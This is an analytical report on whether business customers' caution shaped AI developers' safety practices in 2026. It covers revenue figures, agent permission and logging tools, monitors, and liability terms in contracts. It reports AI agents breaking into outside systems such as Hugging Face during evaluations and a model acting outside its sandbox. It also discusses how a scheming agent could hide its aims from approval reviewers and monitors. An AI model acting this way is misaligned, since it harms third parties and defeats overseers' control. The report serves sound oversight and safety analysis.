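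These percentages could hide a reaction by large customers, because a business counts as a customer until it stops paying completely. About 1% of firms account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, so a few dozen big companies could cut back sharply without changing the table. But the spending data don't show businesses moving away from OpenAI either. Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* cites an analysis of about 120,000 companies by OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models. Anthropic's share of these companies' spending on the two developers fell from three-quarters at the start of the year to about half by September. According to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), business spending on model use grew in October by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic.

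JPMorgan Chase was among the customers spending more. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the two companies had recently agreed a partnership that included access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models. JPMorgan already had early access to Anthropic's. Fear of attacks led the bank to buy more from OpenAI, whose agents had just carried one out. This was not necessarily careless, since the bank can use such models to find weaknesses in its own systems before attackers do.

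Customers could have left if they had wanted to. Ramp observed in its September figures that switching between models was becoming easier and that customers had the stronger position in contract negotiations. Many already paid for more than one developer's models.

Enterprise buyers did react when a safety problem interrupted their own work. In June the US government, reportedly worried that people could misuse Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for cyberattacks, ordered the company to suspend access for foreign nationals. Anthropic temporarily disabled both models. In IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*, a security consultant says the uncertainty led many clients to plan better than ever before. The article recommends using several kinds of model and building systems that let a company swap one for another. This fits the pattern in the event studies, because the buyers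 themselves lost something. However, they mainly protected themselves against the next interruption, which does not require anyone to build a safer model.

### What the revenue figures can show

OpenAI's revenue also grew faster in the third quarter, which included the attack, than in the second. It rose by 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Revenue Growth Reportedly Slows As Anthropic Pulls Ahead*, and by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure comes from one unnamed person in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), though The Wall Street Journal also saw documents that OpenAI had prepared for investors.

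OpenAI doesn't publish accounts, and some earlier reports of its revenue were badly wrong. On 29 September, CNA's *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says* relied on a single unnamed source. Annualised revenue often means one month's revenue multiplied by 12. Nine days later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors its annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion.

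A source in Wheatley's *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (2026) said the gap arose because the higher number included gross revenue from OpenAI's partners, to make it comparable with Anthropic's figures. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) instead says that investors had added 70% growth to a $40 billion estimate from August.

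The lower figure fits the quarterly results. OpenAI said its annualised revenue grew by 77% during the third quarter, so the lower figure implies that it began the quarter at about $28 billion, close to four times its second-quarter revenue. Its annualised revenue from businesses more than doubled over the same period. It is therefore fairly certain that revenue grew, though the exact amounts are uncertain.

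The attack may still have hurt OpenAI, which might have grown even faster without it. Brockman credits the recovery to a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and to better tools for coding and office work. OpenAI also cut its prices aggressively.

Anthropic's slowdown in the third quarter is also hard to interpret. Worry about rogue agents may have put off some customers, but thezvi blames weaker models, and Ramp attributes most of the slowdown in business spending on AI to falling prices. Investors quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO* also worried about competition and prices. The article mentions public concern about rogue agents as a possible problem for the share sale. But the week before the listing, investors had already asked for several times more shares than Anthropic was offering, according to Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits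 $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*.

Investors' trust may matter more to OpenAI than customers' trust, since the company's revenue still doesn't cover its costs. Business Today reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, which is larger than its revenue. By early November, OpenAI had raised less than half of the $30 billion it initially wanted, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion rather than the $1.4 trillion it had sought. Mint attributes the difficulty to general nervousness about AI. The new valuation was still far above the previous $852 billion, so any damage from the attack only reduced the size of the increase.

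### Who made the developers slow down

Both companies did become more careful in some ways. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the attack. OpenAI later cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's safety standards. Anthropic suspended some security tests and paused its riskier training environments.

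OpenAI said it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own behaviour, and the public record contains no demand from customers that would explain the decision better. Its business revenue was growing very fast at the time, so it was not responding to a visible loss of customers. It might still have acted to protect its reputation and avoid such a loss, and quick action after July may have reassured customers who would otherwise have left.

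Government pressure is much easier to find. California sued OpenAI over the attack, and OpenAI linked its outside evaluators to its promises under the White House Accord. In June, Anthropic lost the use of its best products until it had dealt with the government's concerns. According to Hindustan Times (2026), it restored access in early July after reworking the safeguards and, by its own account, working more closely with officials on testing before release. A government can require changes to a model for every customer at once, which a single bank cannot do. But Constantin notes that Europe's rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blames for the attack.

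The press and the victim kept the attack in public view. Business Today reported that Sam Altman cited safety concerns in September when he called it a bad time to take OpenAI public, so the incidents probably affected when the company would sell shares.

Pressure from staff is harder to see from outside. Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports pro-AI candidates for Congress, and told employees on Slack that it had become a distraction. He said people had come to see the fund as opposed to safety. This suggests OpenAI's leaders care what staff and the public think. But the decision concerned political spending, not the attack, and it isn't known whether employees asked for it.

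Most of these responses would probably have happened even if customers had been indifferent. The third of the four tests therefore gives strong reason not to credit enterprise caution with the slowdowns of 2026.

### What a month's delay costs

A developer that wants to protect its revenue has to compare the customers it might lose after an incident with the sales it would give up by waiting. Suppose that its revenue grows by a fraction *g* each quarter, and that extra safety work puts the whole business *d* months behind where it would have been. The share of revenue it loses while it remains behind is

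1 − (1 + *g*)^(−*d*/3)

At growth of 45% a quarter, roughly Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026, revenue rises by about 13% a month. A company one month behind therefore earns 1/1.13 of what it would have earned, or about 12% less. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that the amended prospectus puts growth slightly higher, with revenue rising from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion, but the shortfall is still about 12%. On $17 billion of quarterly revenue, that is about $2 billion for each quarter the lag lasts.

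| Growth per quarter | Revenue lost, one month behind | Revenue lost, two months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 140% (Anthropic, second quarter of 2026) | 25% | 44% |
| 45% (Anthropic, third quarter) | 12% | 22% |
| 18% (OpenAI, second quarter) | 5% | 10% |

Suppose an incident is certain unless the developer waits a month. At 45% growth, waiting pays for itself only if the incident would drive away at least about 12% of revenue for as long as the lag from waiting would last. If the top 1% of firms provide 80% of revenue, they could cause that loss by cutting their spending by only 15%.

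Because a real incident is not certain, the loss needed to justify waiting is much larger than if it were. If waiting lowers the chance of an incident by 25 percentage points, the incident would have to cost the developer nearly half of its revenue. If waiting lowers it by only 10 points, even losing every customer would not be enough. If customers stay away four times as long as the lag lasts, the loss needed in the 10-point case falls to about 29% of revenue. Reputation is also a weak defence against unlikely disasters, because a developer cannot lose more than all of its business, however many people it harms.

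The 12% is best understood as an upper bound, because it assumes that delaying one model holds back every source of growth by a full month. During the delay, the developer can still sell its older models, sign up customers and add computers. It may also catch up later, or do some of the safety work alongside the rest of the project.

Sales of Fable 5 suggest how much lower the true cost can be. A month after its release, the model accounted for 11.4% of spending on Anthropic's models by businesses in Ramp's token data. These businesses are more technical than average, so the share among all customers was probably smaller. If Anthropic had released the model a month later and half of that money had gone to older Claude models instead, the delay would have cost it less than 6% of a month's revenue.

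The developer would lose more than a month of growth, breaking the bound, if customers left for a rival during the delay and never came back. OpenRouter's figures show that spending can move quickly between developers, though this would also help a delayed developer win it back. The danger would largely disappear if every developer delayed. thezvi interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow frontier development on its own, beyond admitting evaluators.

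By the same calculation, the July attack could have cut OpenAI's third-quarter revenue by 12% only if the company had been on course to grow by about 69% instead of the 49% it achieved. That is possible, since its new products were selling well, but it would have been a very large jump from 18% the quarter before. OpenAI's executives can judge the loss better than outsiders because they have internal forecasts. If they found that few customers had left, fear of losing customers will restrain them less the next time a test shows warning signs.

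## Permission, identity and logging tools for agents, and their use inside developers

An AI developer with little fear of losing customers might still use the tools it builds for them on its own agents. If banks want software that limits what an agent can access and records what it does, then once the developer has written it, running its own agents under it should take little extra work. The banks' caution would then affect the developer's internal use of agents, which the banks' own logins and approval queues don't cover.

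### One request through the bank's systems

The bank's invoice agent might need a supplier's account details from a database that another company runs. Many agents connect to such databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to outside tools and data.

The database first has to identify who or what is making the request. Model Context Protocol (2026), the revision of the standard dated 28 July, recommends that the program running the agent identify itself by the address of a web document that describes the program. This identifies the program but not the particular agent, so a bank that runs fifty copies of its agent would have to give each one its own account to tell them apart later.

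Next, the agent needs a credential. An employee's password would let it do everything the employee can. MCP instead relies on OAuth 2.1, a set of rules for giving programs temporary tokens with limited permissions. The bank's agent might get a token that only lets it read supplier details for an hour.

In the basic version of MCP, each employee decides whether the agent should get that token by authorising each connection. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an extension that lets the company's IT or security team decide instead, by setting rules in the identity provider, the service that checks staff logins. The bank's request would then go through five steps.

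1. An employee in the payments department logs in once through the identity provider.
2. The agent's program asks the identity provider for access to the supplier database.
3. The identity provider checks the bank's rules, which might allow only payments staff to use that database.
4. If the rules allow it, the identity provider issues a signed statement to that effect.
5. The database's own authorisation system checks the signature and issues the token.

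Atlassian, a software company whose products support this method, explains that the identity provider signs each statement for one specific service. A statement for the supplier database would therefore not give access to the bank's payment system.

Some tasks take longer than an hour or turn out to need more access. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that hosts MCP, the July revision clarifies how an agent's program can request more permissions partway through a task while keeping those it asked for earlier. The program can also request a refresh token, which it exchanges for a new pass when the old one expires. An agent with a refresh token can keep working after its first hour, so the bank cannot rely on the time limit alone to stop it.

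The token determines which outside systems the agent can use, but the bank also has to control what the agent does on the bank's own computers. OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent, Codex, describes two such controls. A sandbox limits which files Codex can change and whether it can use the network. An approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask for permission, for instance before it acts outside the sandbox. A similar approval policy could hold the invoice agent's drafts until an employee releases them.

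The bank also needs a record of all this. Codex can send the customer's logging system a record of users' requests, approval decisions, tool results and the network connections it allowed or refused. An ordinary security log might show only that a file changed, while these records also help explain why. A log is much less useful if the agent can edit it, so the bank should keep it in a system where the agent has no account.

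Finally, the bank must be able to withdraw access. Under the MCP extension, access depends on an employee's role and group memberships, and the Agentic AI Foundation says it can change when the employee moves department or leaves. If an administrator removes someone from the payments group, that person's agent can no longer get new passes to the supplier database. A pass it already holds may keep working until it expires, which is a good reason to make passes short-lived.

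### What business customers asked for

The central login is the clearest case of businesses getting a tool they wanted. In June, Carleton (2026) announced in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* that the extension was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and the identity company Okta were adopting it. Carleton, who helps maintain MCP, says people working on MCP had heard that authorisation and repeated consent prompts were among the biggest problems businesses had in managing connections. InfoQ (2026) adds that the older method, in which every user authorises every tool, did not scale well in larger organisations.

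Much of this complaint was about inconvenience. The extension gave security teams central control, but it also spared employees a lot of clicking, and a company that cared only about convenience would have asked for much the same thing. Business demand clearly helped produce the extension, but it is less clear how much of that demand came from caution.

Convenience was also a reason for the sandbox. Wiesen, an OpenAI engineer, recalls that when he joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command or let Codex run everything unchecked. That was a problem for home users as well as banks. Cautious organisations are more likely to be the reason for the compliance logs, since OpenAI provides them to business and education customers, though it doesn't say who asked for them.

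### OpenAI's use of its own product

The best evidence that a developer uses these tools on its own agents is *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, published in May (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI says it designed Codex alongside "the controls organizations need for safe deployment", and describes how its own staff work under them.

OpenAI requires its employees to run Codex inside a sandbox, and they cannot override the settings that administrators enforce. Codex can connect to a list of expected websites but needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Staff must log in through OpenAI's business account, so their agents' activity appears in the same kind of compliance logs that a business customer, such as a bank, would get. When a security alert involves Codex, an AI agent reads the logs, compares what the employee asked for with what Codex did, and passes its analysis to the security team.

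OpenAI wrote this account partly to sell Codex, and the post does not mention an outside check. But its sample settings make it more specific than a general promise to be careful. The settings were also needed, because OpenAI's researchers found that a sizable minority of its own Codex users had written rules that gave the agent far too much freedom. A developer's staff can be as impatient with security as anyone else, so it helps that administrators can set limits for them.

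OpenAI would need some way to control its coding agents even if it had no business customers, but it might have built simpler tools for its own staff, or built the same ones later. Customers probably deserve some credit for controls that work across thousands of computers and produce records an auditor can read, because a large company needs such controls before it can use agents widely.

One important tool went in the other direction, from internal use at OpenAI to its customers. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a second AI agent that decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox, based on the user's request, the company's security policy and the likely damage. By the end of April 2026, most use of the Codex desktop app within OpenAI, measured by the text the model processed, had auto-review turned on. OpenAI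 says this internal use made it more confident about offering the tool more widely.

OpenAI had its own reasons to build Auto-review, since its staff wanted to run long tasks without constant interruptions, but customers may still improve it. OpenAI published the code and expects oversight tools to improve through real use, simulated attacks and public scrutiny. If a bank finds a flaw in Auto-review, OpenAI may then be able to fix it for its own agents too.

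### Fewer stops for approval

Auto-review also shows how the same demand could raise risk. With it, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than when users approve actions by hand. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. Auto-review checks the other 720, approving 713 and refusing seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue in four of the seven refused cases, so a person has to step in only three times.

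Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent requests for approval are dangerous because people tire of them and approve commands they don't understand, or switch to Full Access, a mode in which the sandbox blocks nothing. In tests on artificial cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of the actions in which an overeager agent would have sent data somewhere it shouldn't, weakened security or done something irreversible. It refused 99.3% of the most serious attempts to hijack the agent, but only about 90% in a test with a wider range of attacks.

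Whether Auto-review makes a company safer depends on what its staff would otherwise have done. Suppose the company's agents attempt 100 dangerous actions a month, split evenly between two halves of the staff. One half checks by hand and stops 95% of the dangerous actions it sees, while the other half uses Full Access and stops none. Between 52 and 53 dangerous actions would then get through. If everyone used Auto-review instead, and it stopped 90%, ten would get through.

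The company might then give its agents more work because they need less attention. With these invented numbers, their workload would have to grow more than fivefold for more dangerous actions to get through than before. But if every employee had been checking carefully by hand, only five would have got through before Auto-review, and Auto-review would double that number even if the agents' workload stayed the same.

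The comparison covers how many dangerous actions get through, but not how bad they are. Better controls may also lead a company to trust agents with more important systems. Trębacz and colleagues hope that agents will eventually have the same permissions as employees. They place this in the "far future", but add in a footnote that this might mean late 2026.

### Agents that work for days

Approving each action separately works less well when an agent works for a long time. Even if a reviewer stops 90% of dangerous actions, the chance that it misses at least one out of ten is

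1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

if each miss is independent of the others. In practice, a weakness in the reviewer may cause it to miss several similar actions, so the misses would come in clusters.

A series of actions can be unacceptable even when each one looks fine. An agent that orders office supplies might make fifty reasonable purchases that together exceed the year's budget. An employee who approves each order separately may not notice until the budget is spent.

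OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did unwanted things that OpenAI's existing tests had not covered, including acting outside its sandbox. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on what it had seen, and trained the model to retain its instructions better over long tasks.

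OpenAI then added a monitor that checks the whole course of the model's work for signs that the model is bypassing a user's limits or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue. Users can also see more of what the model has done.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later reported seeing no serious circumvention since. This is encouraging, but OpenAI chose the situations and judged the results itself.

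Customers could not have asked for this monitor, because OpenAI found the problem in a model they did not have. They may well want something like it when they run agents for days, and OpenAI says the experience will shape future releases. The developer's caution would then protect customers, whereas the bank's caution would affect catastrophic risk through influence in the opposite direction, from customer to developer.

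### Where the controls did not reach

The controls on staff who use Codex did not extend to all of OpenAI's research. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI acknowledges that training and evaluation work often lacked the safeguards that protect its products. The company had turned some of them off for the evaluation that led to the attack, to measure what its models could do in a cyberattack.

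The report suggests that product controls would have helped. OpenAI applied Auto-review to recorded runs from the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. OpenAI also built a new test of how often a model attacks systems it should leave alone. With the Codex product's instructions and surrounding software, this rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate with the simpler instructions that OpenAI uses to test research models.

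OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and it benefits if customers believe that its products are safer than its laboratory. The models might also have acted differently if Auto-review had been refusing their requests at the time. Still, the results suggest that tools for customers could reduce danger inside a developer. But having such a tool is not enough, since OpenAI already had Auto-review in April and the attack took place in July.

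Monitoring had a similar gap. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company had focused its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on its frontier reinforcement learning, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

OpenAI has since required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also monitors every use of Astra that involves tools. The first stage inspects the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. Anything worrying goes to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes.

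What happens after an alert is less clear. Fortune (2026) reports that an alert triggers an automatic pause if nobody resolves it within 30 minutes. OpenAI's documents say only that staff are "expected to pause" the work if they cannot show within that time that the alert was false. The technical report says OpenAI was still working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

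Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings before the attack. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. If so, staff would have had time to stop the attack, but they would have needed to take the alert more seriously than the earlier warnings.

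OpenAI estimates that this kind of monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot by task. OpenAI says it widened the monitoring because of the Hugging Face attack, rapid progress in its research, and early signs that Astra might be extremely capable at hacking. It doesn't mention requests from buyers.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies its risk process to models the company has released externally, but only "in some cases" to those it uses internally, for risks that come from models circumventing oversight. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* includes a broader goal of preventing dangerous use both through its products and within the company, but Anthropic also had gaps in practice.

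### Anthropic's move of engineers to security

Anthropic began a large effort to secure its own systems in April 2026, before the incidents of that summer became public. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from training models to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its usual work. Most had done so by early summer.

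Many of the results resemble what a cautious bank would want from its own IT department. Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data. Its computing clusters now block outgoing connections by default, and internal services must verify each other's identity before communicating. It also places its most autonomous internal agents in sandboxes or has classifiers check what they do. Automated reviewers examine changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect.

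Anthropic gives three reasons for the effort. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, Anthropic's own use of autonomous agents had outgrown the usual ways of controlling access and monitoring activity, and the company was adding computers and software faster than a security team of fixed size could protect them. Business customers would welcome better protection of their data, but Anthropic does not say they asked for the change. The effort also made them wait longer for new features. Their money helped pay for the 150 engineers, but a company with the same revenue and less concern about security could have kept those engineers working on features.

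Anthropic admits that the effort also overlooked evaluations, particularly those that outside organisations ran. The company watched some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but usually had software review a sample of the records afterwards. In July it discovered that its models had broken into real systems during such evaluations. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to those incidents, because they took place in another organisation's test environment.

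Anthropic then built a classifier for its internal evaluations. If a model seems to be trying to escape, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a similar classifier for its riskier training environments and extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. It was also working on controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. Like OpenAI, Anthropic added its most relevant safeguards after its own agents had caused trouble.

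### Agents that work against their overseers

The bank mainly worries that its agent will make a mistake or that an outsider will hijack it. A catastrophe could also start with an agent that secretly pursues its own aims against the people supervising it, which researchers call scheming. An approval tool that handles mistakes well may offer little protection against scheming, because it judges an action's safety from the agent's request, and a scheming agent would not be honest about its purpose.

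Trębacz and colleagues explicitly warn against treating Auto-review as protection against scheming, and recommend other kinds of monitoring for that purpose. A further weakness against scheming is that the reviewer is itself an OpenAI model. In the company's tests, more powerful models were better at recognising danger. But if a new model were secretly working against OpenAI, using it as the reviewer too would be risky, while an older, more trustworthy model might miss more.

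OpenAI has a separate monitor for its internal coding agents. IT Brief Australia reported in March 2026 that the monitor had covered tens of millions of coding sessions over five months, and that no real session had triggered the highest alert level, which is for serious cases such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the monitor. It caught everything employees had reported on their own.

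These numbers are some evidence that scheming was rare or absent at the time. But employees can report only what they notice, so matching their reports is a fairly easy test for the monitor. The count would also have been zero if an agent had hidden its aims from both the employees and the monitor.

Building AI also creates dangers that a bank doesn't face. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends four safeguards for developers that use agents for much of their research. Developers should understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even when agents do that work. Developers should also be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs. Finally, they should tell their governments quickly about new catastrophic risks and have strong enough information security.

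Tools for businesses help most with the last of these. They may also help with the second, because a record of which agent used which computers is a good starting point. But a bank's invoice agent has no reason to train a frontier model, so the bank is unlikely to pay for software that recognises an unauthorised training run. The tools also do little to help researchers understand a model trained by other models, and they don't make a developer tell its government about a danger.

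The best reply is that simple limits do not depend on an agent's motives. If a token gives no access to the payment system, neither a careless agent nor a scheming one can use it to get in. To get around the limit, an agent has to find a flaw in the software that enforces it. A capable agent may succeed, but the attempt may attract attention. OpenAI's technical report concludes that giving each account as little access as possible, isolating systems and checking identities strictly remain as important as before. It adds that no single control is completely reliable, so companies need several that do not depend on one another.

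Two controls that each fail 10% of the time would both fail only 1% of the time if their failures were independent. If both rely on the same software, one flaw could defeat both, and the second control adds little. A developer that copies its customers' tools therefore gains most when it adds them to separate protections of its own.

Logs can also help people find out what happened, even when they fail to prevent it. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, Anthropic said its earliest incident took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing its evaluation records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. Reading the records sooner could have exposed the problem much earlier, but without them Anthropic might never have found it.

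OpenAI's investigation began similarly on 19 July, when a monitoring tool detected unusual activity involving the accounts of an internal research system. The attack was already over, but the alert led staff to the evaluation, which they stopped. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face recognised them as ones its attacker had taken, which helped both companies realise they were probably investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, so the agents could no longer use those two.

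## Contracts and insurance

Contracts and insurance could each pass a bank's caution back to the company that trains the model. A log may show that an agent deleted the bank's supplier records, but the bank's contract with the developer largely determines who pays to restore them. If the developer must pay, it has a reason to build an agent that is less likely to delete records. If an insurer must pay, it has a reason to require safeguards before it sells a policy.

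### Who pays when an agent deletes data

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, its standard contract for businesses, contained a warranty disclaimer as of 23 November 2026. Anthropic supplies its models "as is", makes no promise about their quality, and leaves customers to judge whether the output suits their purposes.

The terms also cap Anthropic's liability at the "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months". They exclude some losses entirely, including lost profits, revenue and data.

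Suppose the bank has paid Anthropic $1 million over the past year and the deletion costs the bank $20 million. The bank bears at least $19 million of that loss. It may well bear the remaining $1 million too, since Anthropic could argue that the whole claim is for lost data. These limits apply even if Anthropic was negligent, though only as far as the law permits.

OpenAI's customers are in a similar position. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, say of its agent features, "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." Users must also set limits for the agents and review their actions. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's general agreement with businesses is a little more generous than Anthropic's terms. OpenAI promises that its services will broadly match their documentation, and the 12-month cap doesn't apply to gross negligence (extreme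 carelessness) or wilful misconduct. The bank could therefore recover more if it proved gross negligence.

According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, OpenAI kept the 12-month cap in its terms dated January 2026. ConductAtlas also lists a 12-month cap for Cohere, another AI developer, so a bank can't easily avoid the cap by changing supplier.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI send disputes to arbitration, and Anthropic's customers give up the right to join a class action. If one fault in a model deleted data at a thousand banks, each bank would have to bring its own claim. Many would decide that recovering a year's fees was not worth the legal costs.

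### When an outsider sues

An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's costs if an outsider sues. If a publisher sues a bank over text that Claude wrote, Anthropic will defend the bank and pay the judgment, with no cap. The indemnity also covers claims about the data Anthropic used to train the model. It covers only intellectual property claims, so it wouldn't help if the bank's agent sent a supplier's private records to a stranger.

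OpenAI offers a similar indemnity, but a customer can lose its protection if it switched off or ignored the relevant filtering or safety features. Insurers impose similar conditions, but this one makes the customer, not OpenAI, more careful.

Customers also give indemnities. Developers' usage policies list what customers may not do with a model. If the bank breaks Anthropic's policy and an outsider sues Anthropic as a result, the bank must pay, again with no cap. OpenAI's 2025 agreement goes further by covering claims related to any application the customer builds on OpenAI's models, even if the customer broke no rule. OpenAI could therefore make the bank pay for some harm to outsiders, which reduces OpenAI's own reason to prevent that harm.

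### What the customer may find out

An audit right lets a customer inspect its supplier, or send someone to do so. OpenAI's 2025 agreement instead lets the customer request a copy of the latest independent audit reports once a year. These audits cover the security of the services OpenAI sells, so the customer would learn little from them about how OpenAI's researchers run an unreleased model.

The standard terms also include few requirements to report incidents. Customers of both companies must promptly report a compromised account, and OpenAI must notify customers if an update makes its services much less useful. A bank that wanted to be told when models escape from a test environment would have to negotiate its own clause.

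Even a bank that learned of such an incident might find it expensive to leave. Under the 2025 agreement, a customer that has committed to a minimum spend generally still owes it after ending the contract, unless OpenAI broke the contract. An attack on another company isn't obviously a breach of the bank's contract. Anthropic's standard terms let either side end the contract at any time, so its customers can more easily punish it by leaving, at least if they haven't separately committed to a minimum spend.

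### How much Anthropic could owe

If every customer claimed a full year's fees at once, Anthropic would owe roughly its revenue for the past 12 months. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that this revenue was $35 billion at the end of September 2026. Sacra, which publishes data for investors, reports that customers paying at least $100,000 supplied $26.1 billion, or 74%, of the total. That implies a total of about $35.3 billion, which is consistent with thezvi's figure.

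Anthropic could afford to pay $35 billion, since its cash and short-term investments in June were nearly four times that. It would almost certainly owe far less, because the total would reach $35 billion only if every customer suffered a recoverable loss of at least a year's fees.

There were more than 11,900 large customers, so their average cap was about $2.2 million. That is very little for a company whose agents can reach its main databases. New customers have even less protection, since a bank that gives an agent wide access in its first month can recover only what it has paid so far. Many customers are in roughly this position because Anthropic has grown so fast that the second and third quarters of 2026 supplied about four-fifths of the year's revenue.

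The $35 billion limit is approximate. Large customers may have privately negotiated higher caps, and the cap excludes the indemnity for intellectual property, so copyright claims could add to the total. Consumers have a different cap, which ConductAtlas quotes as the greater of six months' fees or $100. Anthropic has about 40 million smaller customers, and $100 each would come to $4 billion. They paid roughly $9 billion over the year, so the consumer cap changes the total only modestly.

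Under these contracts, Anthropic would owe no more for an accident that costs customers $500 billion than for one that costs them $50 billion, if every customer's losses exceed its cap in both cases. People outside the contracts, such as the victims of a pandemic that an agent helped to cause, would have no claim under them.

### Whether customers could get better terms

Customers might demand higher caps if they had more bargaining power. The copyright indemnity is the best evidence that important terms can change across the industry. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* describes how Anthropic adopted one in late 2023, after Microsoft, Adobe, OpenAI, IBM and Google had done so. Business customers had reason to want the indemnity, since they could be sued over a model's training data through no fault of their own. Competition for those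 customers probably explains why it spread, though the order of adoption alone doesn't prove this.

Damage done by agents seems harder for developers to cover than claims over training data. Developers know what data they trained on, and one legal defence can serve all their customers. But the damage an agent does depends heavily on what access the customer gave it, so a developer that promised to pay for all of it would be relying on the security of thousands of other companies. That is a fair reason to limit the promise, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be 12 months' fees.

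Some customers have bargaining power. Ramp judged in September that these customers had the upper hand in contract negotiations, and OpenAI was cutting prices. Yet in November, several months after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside systems, both companies' terms still left customers with most of the loss from an agent's mistake. Customers may have used their bargaining power to get lower prices rather than more protection from such losses.

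The effect of a higher cap would depend on how it is calculated. Counting three years of fees instead of one would raise Anthropic's total exposure only from about $35 billion to $38 billion, because the company earned so little before late 2025. A cap of three times the last year's fees would raise it to about $105 billion. Even then, Tsoy's model suggests that a developer that takes on more of its customers' losses may charge them more.

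A few other clauses could do more to reduce catastrophic risk. The bank could require notice of serious incidents during internal deployment, or a right to end the contract without paying its remaining commitment if the developer stops outside evaluators from publishing. These clauses would give the bank information about unreleased models and a credible way to act on it. They would also place little burden on a careful developer, which makes them easier to negotiate than a higher cap.

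Other customer demands could increase the risk. At present, Anthropic can suspend a service immediately if it believes the service is at risk, under attack or prohibited by law, and it owes customers nothing for the interruption. Large customers such as banks reasonably want a reliable service, but if they negotiated full compensation for lost business, a developer would owe them large sums whenever it withdrew a model. It might then wait for stronger evidence of danger before acting, and the delay could increase the harm.

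### What tort law adds

Tort law lets people claim compensation for wrongful harm even if they have no contract with whoever caused it, so a liability cap in the bank's contract doesn't bind a stranger whose computers an AI agent breaks into. Tort law also applies to a developer's internal deployment, which most of the contract terms don't cover.

An injured third party may struggle to show who was at fault. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents, because the law treats them as property. The user gave a harmless instruction and didn't know what would follow. The developer can argue that it supplied a general tool with many lawful uses.

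Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine how an AI agent works, including its goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safety features, as evidence of what the people behind it did wrong. Courts would then divide responsibility among developers, users and the companies in between. If courts accepted this, developers would have a reason to build better safeguards, because doing so would strengthen their defence. This is still only a proposal, and a court could reject it.

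Internal deployment should make liability easier to assign. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had built the model, set the task and run the computers, so it couldn't blame a careless customer. A victim would still have to discover who was responsible, as Hugging Face did with OpenAI's help, but would then have one obvious company to sue.

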